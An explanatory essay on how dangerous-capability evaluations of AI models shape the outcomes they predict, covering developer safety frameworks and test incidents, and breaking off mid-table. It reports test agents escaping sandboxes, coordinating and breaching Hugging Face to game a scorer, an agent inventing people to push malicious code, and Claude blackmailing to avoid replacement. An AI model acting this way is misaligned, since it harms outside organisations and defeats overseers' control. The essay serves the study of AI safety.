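# How dangerous-capability evaluations change the outcomes they predict

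## What a dangerous-capability evaluation predicts

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The best-known tests concern biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. If evaluators report a danger and the developer acts on the report, the harm may never occur. The absence of harm then doesn't show whether the warning was right, because nobody can observe what would have happened if it had been ignored.

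### The tests and who runs them

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes testing for capabilities including knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also lists psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy.

The simplest tests are sets of questions. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It built the set with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government's evaluation body. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. The models generally got half the answers right, and the best got about 67%.

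Other tests give a whole task to an AI agent, which is a model that uses software tools and works through many steps unaided. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes cyber tests in which the institute gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it.

A third kind of evaluation measures uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The direct way to estimate uplift is a controlled trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one run by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had a version of Claude without safeguards.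 The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. This trial was the only one of its kind that the institute listed among seven developers.

Developers run many of these tests on their own models, and some hire outside firms. Governments also test models, but largely on terms set by the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AI Security Institute cannot legally make a company share a model, so it depends on goodwill. They count similar bodies in ten other countries. The American one, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

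A bad result can lead a developer to add technical protections, restrict access, delay release or investigate further (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). An inconclusive result can also lead a developer to add protections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some judgments are more specific. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as some of its predecessors. Levels of capability like these are called capability thresholds, points at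 which a developer or regulator has said that protections must be in place.

### What a test result establishes

A capability claim describes what a model can do under stated conditions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask evaluators to identify the exact system (name, version, whether someone has fine-tuned it) and the test conditions, including settings, tools and computing budget. These details can affect the score. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered its GPT-6 Astra model's score on a biology test by the outside evaluator SecureBio from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had web search and the comparison models did not.

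Dangerous-capability evaluations set a lower bound on what a model can do. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but failure may only reflect poor elicitation, the usual term for drawing out a model's full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws (buffer overflows) in a security benchmark. After other researchers built better supporting software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

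No responsible evaluator asks a model to build a real weapon, so evaluators use proxy tasks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes one in which the firm Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify, in simulation, the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a failed test is reassuring only if a model that cannot do the proxy task also cannot do the dangerous one. For a passed test to be a warning, success on the harmless organisms has to mean that the model would probably succeed on a harmful one. An evaluator can show that a proxy meets the first condition without showing that it meets the second.

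### From what a model can do to what will happen

An outcome prediction is a statement about how likely a harm is to occur in the world. "Someone will use this model to cause an outbreak" is an outcome prediction. "This model can plan the acquisition of a pathogen when tested this way" is a capability claim, and it can be true even if the prediction is false. Ziosi and colleagues likewise warn that capability tests measure what models can do and cannot establish risk by themselves. They add that developers have little guidance on how to combine test results with the other information a risk estimate requires.

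Much of that "everything else" consists of four assumptions. The first is that someone wants to cause the harm, and the evaluator has to decide who. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, bases the testing effort on that decision. Light elicitation may be enough if the feared attacker is an amateur, but a skilled attacker could add tools and retrain the model, so the evaluators must do so too. Predictions about the same model can differ greatly depending on whether the assumed attacker is a teenager or an intelligence service.

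The actor also needs access, which includes getting the model to answer as well as having an account. A model may have hazardous knowledge but refuse requests for it, so *FUSE* (2026), a framework for these evaluations, separately scores a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to misuse, and the harmfulness of its answers when it complies. Measuring knowledge alone overstates the risk, while relying on a high refusal rate can understate it because a few usable answers may be enough for an attacker.

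Some obstacles remain after the model has helped. The participants in Anthropic's trial produced written plans, but turning a plan into a weapon also takes materials, equipment, practical skill, time and secrecy. How much these obstacles matter depends on the setting. For example, an agent that already has permission to run a company's servers faces fewer obstacles than a chatbot. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a narrow ability can have large consequences when it works through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities can add up to effective action in the right workflow.

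Last, the target's defences have to fail. An attack may not work, for example, if the model finds a software flaw that the vendor repaired a month ago.

An evaluator can judge the capability correctly and still be wrong about the outcome, in either direction, by misjudging any of the four factors. People can also change most of these factors after reading the evaluation.

### Why the capability usually outlasts the response

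A mitigation is any measure taken to reduce harm from a model. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe the mitigations that Google DeepMind bases its plans on. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor for misuse and cut off users who attempt it, limit access to vetted customers, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft. They can also help defenders, for instance by using AI to patch critical infrastructure before attackers reach it.

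Nearly all of this changes access or defences and leaves the model's underlying ability as it was. Similarly, once a hospital stocks an antidote, people who swallow the poison survive, but the lethal dose without treatment is the same as before. It would be a mistake to lower the estimate of that dose because the deaths have stopped.

A case from OpenAI in October 2026 shows unusually clearly how refusals can change a capability score. Its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no additional training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The two differ in which questions they will answer and who may use them. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. To estimate the ability that safety training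 may hide, OpenAI also calculated a score for Rosalind that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which came to 85.0%. The company's indicative threshold for "high" capability on this test is 80%, so whether Rosalind reaches it depends on how refusals are scored.

Evaluators distinguish a pre-mitigation evaluation, which tests a model without its safeguards, from a post-mitigation evaluation, which tests it with them. Refusal training is harder to remove than a filter or an access rule because it alters the model itself, so developers keep a "helpful-only" version with little or none of that training. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign, the helpful-only version fell well short of running one unaided, and the fully trained version refused. The helpful-only result is about the model's ability, whereas the refusal is evidence about a mitigation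 and could disappear while the ability stayed the same.

The safeguards assumed in a forecast of harm "with safeguards" can change after the forecast is made. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio reports that the same model can respond differently to the same biology prompts on different days. The share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November.

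The exception is training that removes the capability or never lets it form. The antidote comparison fails here because the developer has changed the poison. Removing an ability from a finished model was still technically hard in 2025, according to Shah and colleagues. Leaving it out from the start works better. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's relative weakness in cyber offence and biology partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. If a developer filters its data because an earlier model alarmed the evaluators, the next model will score low on the same test, but this is no evidence against the earlier finding, which was about a different model.

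### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A reflexive effect is any change in a predicted outcome caused by making, publishing or acting on the prediction. It can make the outcome more likely or less likely.

A self-fulfilling prediction makes its own outcome more likely. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their savings and the bank does not keep all its deposits in cash. More seriously, a doctor who expects a patient to die may withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the prognosis.

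A self-defeating prediction makes its own outcome less likely. A traffic reporter warns of a long jam on the coast road, enough drivers go another way, and the road stays clear. The reporter may have been right about what would have happened if everyone had ignored the warning, but nobody can observe that counterfactual outcome. Evaluators who warn that a model is dangerous generally hope their warning will likewise prevent the harm they predict.

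With a dangerous-capability evaluation, the effect passes through a chain of events:

1. Evaluators test a model and obtain a result.
2. They report it, perhaps as a bare capability claim, perhaps with a forecast of harm.
3. A developer or a government decides what to do.
4. Someone puts a mitigation in place.
5. The mitigation changes the outcome, so that a harm becomes rarer, smaller or absent.
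6. The outcome enters the record that people use to judge the next test.

The last step leads back to the first. Comparing predictions with outcomes is good practice, and Ziosi and colleagues note that some risk-management standards call for it. But comparing the forecast from step 2 directly with the outcome from step 5 leaves out step 4. The evaluators' forecast of harm from an unprotected model then looks like a mistaken forecast about the protected one.

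In a hypothetical example, a team of evaluators tests a new model and concludes that it could help an attacker. They estimate a 10% chance of a serious incident in the following year if the developer releases the model without safeguards, and a 1% chance if the developer releases it with safeguards. Each figure is a conditional forecast, a probability stated for a named condition. The developer releases the model with safeguards, and no serious incident occurs that year.

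At the end of the year, one of the company's directors calls the 10% figure alarmist because nothing happened. One of the evaluators replies that nothing happened because of the safeguards. They disagree about what would have happened if the developer had released the model without safeguards, and neither has a record of that because the developer used them.

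## How a finding of danger leads to measures that prevent the harm

The developer in that example added safeguards because of what its evaluators reported. The large AI companies have written policies for responding to evaluations in this way. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies.

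### Early warnings and the safety margin

The process in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts with "early warning evaluations", which estimate how close a model is to a critical capability level. At that level, a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google also sets a lower alert threshold to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The distance between the two levels is the safety buffer.

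When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google's staff and, if needed, outside experts examine it more closely. They then draw up a response plan, which usually means applying mitigations. If the model is far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead. Reviewers therefore find some false alarms before anyone has changed the model's release.

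The buffer is necessary because models can improve quickly between assessments. *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024) reported that scores on most of Google DeepMind's tests rose by about 20% in the two or three months between two Gemini models. A few weeks of deliberate elicitation added roughly another 30%.

Nobody knows how wide the buffer between an early warning and the dangerous ability should be. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold margin in scale. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one (Anthropic 2026). It dropped the sixfold figure. There may also be no gap to measure, because, as *Declare and Justify* points out, an early-warning ability and the dangerous ability could appear together if both result from the same underlying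 improvement.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe the problem mathematically. A model has a true level of danger, *y*, and evaluators estimate it from the most severe test the model passes. Tests above *y* always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests have the same sensitivity *k* at every level, the chance of noticing that a model has passed a threshold *T* is

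1 − e^(−*k*(*y* − *T*)).

With *k* = 1, evaluators have a 39% chance of noticing a model that is half a unit past the alert threshold, and an 86% chance when it is two units past. To have a 90% chance of noticing a model by the time it reaches the critical level, a developer would have to set the threshold 2.3 units below that level. More sensitive tests would allow a narrower margin. The formula shows why weak tests produce late warnings, though its units are abstract and Bova and colleagues concede that real sensitivities are difficult to measure.

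Their model has no false alarms because it assumes that every passed test proves the corresponding danger. In practice, false alarms arise when evaluators infer a real danger from success on a proxy task. In 2024, Phuong described the link between DeepMind's tests and the threats that motivated them as "very rough".

### Thresholds and the safeguards they require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic also has thresholds for models that could sabotage important work and for models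 that could automate research.

A model reaches Google's critical level for these weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm.

When Google says that a model has reached a critical capability level, it is claiming that the model has a certain capability and forecasting harm if no mitigations are applied. But reaching the level prompts Google to apply mitigations, so that condition stops being true soon after the company makes the forecast.

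OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two main capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI has to protect against a Critical model even if it never plans to sell it, since the model could cause harm inside the company's own systems. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach, and in August the company began rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

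The safeguards are fairly similar. Anthropic calls its main set ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level 3". It includes classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, along with exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security against theft of the weights. Google's list largely matches the mitigations Shah and colleagues described. For a model at a critical level, Google also requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

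*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, approves of the direction of OpenAI's safeguards against misuse but says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

### The decision to release

The final decision depends on residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to outside customers.

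Google lists several considerations for this decision, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what rival models can do, and what related incidents have occurred. If data suggest that people rarely attempt a kind of misuse, Google can release a model with weaker mitigations against it.

This use of history can go wrong because earlier mitigations affect the record. Suppose strong filters persuade most would-be attackers not to try. The company records few attempts, concludes that few people are interested, and relaxes the filters on the next model. Counting attempts is still better than counting successful attacks, because the logs include blocked requests, but it misses the people who never tried.

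### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version of its policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

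Anthropic still plans to apply ASL-3 protections to models that cross the lower weapons threshold, whatever its competitors do. The change matters most for more capable models, such as those that could automate AI research. Anthropic commits to delaying such a model if it has a significant lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits to a delay if every competitor with a similar model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own fall short of theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but does not promise to.

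The rewrite also replaced fixed lists of controls for future models with a requirement for strong arguments that the risk is low. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models already posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

GovAI judged it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice, but thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic and its competitors acted. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, because people had planned around the promises even if these were a poor guide to what Anthropic would do under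 pressure.

A company's response to a finding of danger now also depends partly on what its competitors have released. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Google reasons that its own release adds little risk if an equally capable model with few protections is already public. The same test result can therefore lead to strong safeguards in one month and weaker ones in another, so a forecaster who wants to predict harm from a model has to predict the company's response too.

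### Acting when tests cannot rule out a danger

Under a precautionary trigger, a developer adds safeguards when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, even if it has not shown that the model has it. Since October 2024, for example, Anthropic has asked for positive evidence that a model is far enough below a threshold, so inconclusive tests no longer count in the model's favour.

Inconclusive results become more common as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It wrote a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That rule means the company does not have to settle whether each new model has crossed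 the threshold.

A developer that acts this way accepts some false alarms in exchange for missing fewer dangers. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Safeguards would cost $50 million whether or not the model has the capability, and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm if it does. The expected benefit is $200 million, so adding the safeguards is sensible. But if the 20% estimate is accurate, four out of five such models won't have the capability, so a later finding that most of these warnings were wrong would be consistent with the developer's estimate.

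When evaluators say "We cannot rule it out", they are describing their evidence. The statement can be true of a harmless model, and a year without incidents does not refute it. One of Google's thresholds uses this wording. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when, given its abilities, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without further mitigations.

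People often retell such decisions as findings. They say OpenAI found that the model was High, when OpenAI had only treated it as High. If nothing bad happens, the cautious decision then looks like a mistaken finding.

### Five decisions and what they left observable

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Uplift trials on acquiring a bioweapon were part of the evidence. The company said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. Afterwards Anthropic could still test the unprotected model, count blocked requests and study successful attempts to get around the classifiers, but it could not observe what people with basic training would have done with an unprotected Opus 4. The July 2026 policy commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving these protections. The company has reached a firmer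 conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, but that is a much later model.

OpenAI made two similar decisions as a precaution. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. The company's framework therefore required safeguards before either model was released. OpenAI has since rated more specialised cyber models High and then Critical. Those ratings show that cyber capabilities were increasing, but not whether GPT-5.3-Codex had already reached High. OpenAI could still find out by testing the old model again with better methods, but no one can now observe how much harm either model would have caused without safeguards.

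In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, to selected organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on network ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent attempts a whole attack. Such tests can show whether a model can break into a network built for the purpose, and evaluators can still run them when few customers have access. But restricting access removes the evidence that a filter on a public model would collect by recording the requests it blocks, because people without access make no requests.

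The fullest public record concerns GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model, based on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments.

OpenAI began responding before it had settled the question. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the preliminary evidence about Astra as one of two reasons for stronger protections throughout training. The other is that another unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI tightened its models' network access and permissions and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls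 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, 25 days after saying it could not rule this out. The company did not need a real attack to reach this conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, meeting the threshold means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and the company required stronger safeguards for it.

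Later news shows that a cyber capability can remain visible after a developer restricts access to it. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. The company also said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. These results are for a different model from Astra, and most are OpenAI's own claims, but Mozilla's classification is an outside check on some of them.

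No one knows how many attacks criminals would have carried out with an unrestricted Astra. OpenAI reported in November that it was seeing more attempts to misuse AI, which supports the assumption that hostile users exist but does not measure what they would have achieved. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so that model has no customers whose behaviour anyone could study.

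### Which errors stay hidden

The table shows what happens when evaluators are right or wrong about whether a model is dangerous, meaning that it would cause serious harm if the developer released it without additional safeguards. For simplicity, the table assumes that developers act on every warning and that the safeguards work.

| | The model is dangerous | The model is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
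| **Evaluators judge it dangerous** | The developer adds safeguards and no harm occurs. Nobody sees that the warning was right. | The developer adds safeguards and no harm occurs. The false alarm stays hidden. |
| **Evaluators judge it safe** | The developer releases it without additional safeguards. Harm occurs and can expose the error. | The developer releases it without additional safeguards. No harm occurs, as the evaluators expected. |

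An alarmist evaluator and an excellent one could therefore have identical records.

Real safeguards sometimes fail, and a dangerous model may go a year without causing an incident. Safeguards can still make a quiet period much weaker evidence about whether the warning was right. Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical, that the annual chance of a serious incident is 10% without safeguards and 1% with them if the warning was right, and that the model adds no risk if the warning was wrong. A quiet year with safeguards is then 99% likely if the warning was right and certain if it was wrong. Ten quiet years with safeguards multiply the odds that the warning was right by 0.90, while ten without safeguards would multiply them by 0.35.

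A false verdict of "safe" can stay hidden too. Attackers may never try to use the model, or investigators may never learn that one did. But when harm occurs and someone traces it to the model, the error becomes obvious. The Hugging Face breach in July exposed an error about containment in this way. OpenAI had relied heavily on sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep a model under test away from other systems. By 18 August the company was rewriting its rules, and in November it wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. When a developer protects a harmless model for a year, no comparable event reveals the mistake.

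*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* offers a reason to worry less about missed dangers. It argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can then withdraw it. This argument is plausible for many cyberattacks, which criminals often repeat against one victim after another, but weaker for biological weapons, because the first successful attack could be the catastrophe. Anthropic's higher threshold covers weapons whose effects could equal or exceed those of COVID-19. A developer also cannot withdraw a model whose weights someone has stolen.

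The imbalance affects evaluators and developers differently. An evaluator who misses a danger may face an inquiry, while one who raises a false alarm will probably never hear about it. This pressure alone would lead evaluators to warn too often, and experience would not correct them. But for the developer, responding to a warning takes computing power, delays releases and means refusing requests from legitimate users. These losses are easy to measure, while the prevented harm goes unrecorded, so managers have reason to want fewer warnings, and many evaluators work for those managers. Which pressure is stronger probably varies from company to company, and cannot be inferred from a record without incidents.

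Formal reviews don't establish whether forecasts of harm were accurate. Anthropic has outsiders check about once a year whether it followed its policy, but they review procedure, not substantive outcomes. Its Risk Reports revisit earlier decisions and changes in safeguards, but they aren't required to score past forecasts of harm. *Declare and Justify* noted in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of forecasting future models' capabilities, and might not see enough generations of models to build one before the models became dangerous.

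Evaluators can still get feedback on their judgement of a model's capabilities. They can retest the model with better tools, or compare an early warning with a later, more thorough assessment, as OpenAI did with Astra. This works best in cybersecurity, where a defender can confirm that a flaw is real and then repair it. In biology, confirming a danger as directly would require someone to make the weapon.

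## How an evaluation can cause harm or distort its own result

A finding of danger usually makes the predicted harm less likely, because developers respond with safeguards, but the evaluation itself can make harm more likely. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the computers of real organisations. Evaluations may also do slower damage by informing attackers, giving developers a score to train towards, or adding to the text that later models learn from.

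An evaluation can also distort its own result. If a high score leads to restrictions or expensive safeguards, a developer has a reason to prefer a low one, and a model capable of strategic behaviour may too. The reported ability can then fall while the real ability stays the same.

### Damage done during testing

The evidence that tests can cause harm directly is strong, because three organisations investigated incidents in their own tests and published the results.

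The largest incident was the breach of Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

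Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research then examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

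OpenAI's own figures also point to the impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The company called the incident a "warning shot", but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it had missed earlier ones. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was.

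OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided the test environment. One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what its developers want.

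Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 test runs of seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It also acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, for example, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules.

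Anthropic found intrusions in about one in 23,500 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one in 12 runs. The two rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted only successful intrusions and AISI also counted attempts. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, since both organisations had switched off protections that public models have. Anthropic says those protections would have blocked what its models did.

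A breach during testing shows that a model can carry out such an attack, but does not confirm a forecast about what customers would do with the released model. Anyone comparing forecasts with incidents should count harm during testing separately from harm after release. Otherwise, a developer that tests its models heavily could appear to have released more dangerous ones.

### What publication tells attackers

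An evaluation report can help attackers even if it contains no instructions, because it can save them the work of finding out what is feasible. Suppose a criminal group has the time for one ambitious project and thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI model could help with it. If a trusted evaluator reports that a model has completed a similar task, the group might raise its estimate to 50% and decide to try.

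How much a report helps attackers depends on whether they can use the model. If the model is public, they can test it themselves, so the report saves them little work. If the developer restricts access, attackers can't use the model, but the report may make its weights a more attractive target for thieves. It also indicates what less protected models may soon be able to do. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to become about as capable as the models in the July incident.

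The case for this hazard is mostly reasoning of this kind, because criminals seldom reveal what persuaded them to attempt something. Published material did change behaviour in the July incident, though the readers were AI agents. Once online, some of them read the ExploitGym paper and its public code. They found a shortcut to the correct answers, but concluded from the paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer, which did not improve their scores. This is good evidence that publishing the details of how a test is scored can be risky, but weak evidence about human attackers.

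Defenders read evaluation reports as well. A software company that learns of a new kind of attack can look for the weakness in its own products and often fix it within days. There are fewer quick fixes in biology, so publishing a detailed finding about a pathogen is harder to justify than publishing an equally detailed one about a web browser.

### When a test becomes a target

Developers can train a model to do well on a test without changing much else about it. Anthropic observed this with a scenario in which Claude could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The scenario tests behavior rather than capability, but the problem is the same. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced the blackmail but did not improve the model's results on a held-out assessment, which the developer keeps out of training.

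Anthropic got better results from a less direct method, training Claude on documents about the principles it wants the model to follow and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The improvement carried over to situations unlike the training material. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. But in new scenarios that Anthropic wrote, some agents secretly tampered with code, and some helped a user commit fraud. A score near zero on the old test is therefore less reassuring now than it would have been when the test was new.

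The same distortion can raise or lower scores on dangerous-capability tests. Refusal training can lower the score, as with GPT-6 Astra. If the questions and answers end up in a later model's training text, the score may rise because the model has memorised them. Training on long practical tasks could teach the dangerous skill itself, which would be worse than distorting the score.

Results might also spur competitors to move faster. This is most plausible in cybersecurity, where the ability to find unknown flaws is both dangerous and commercially valuable. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and announced how many flaws it had found, it was both warning about the model and advertising it. But rival developers already have strong commercial reasons to build models that are good at programming, so it would be very difficult to show that a danger rating sped any of them up.

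### Text about misbehaving AI as training data

Language models first learn from an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of what people write about AI describes machines that deceive their makers or resist being switched off, and evaluation reports about deceptive models add to this text. A model might learn from it that an AI is expected to behave that way, an effect that researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

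Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic as believing that the original source of the blackmail was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This is the developer's explanation after the event, and testing it would take a controlled experiment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text, another on web text with most discussion of AI removed, and the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The documents for one of these two models showed AIs behaving badly when faced with a high-stakes choice, while the documents for the other showed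 them behaving well.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They had written artificial documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios and held out the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios matched by the artificial documents | Held-out scenarios |
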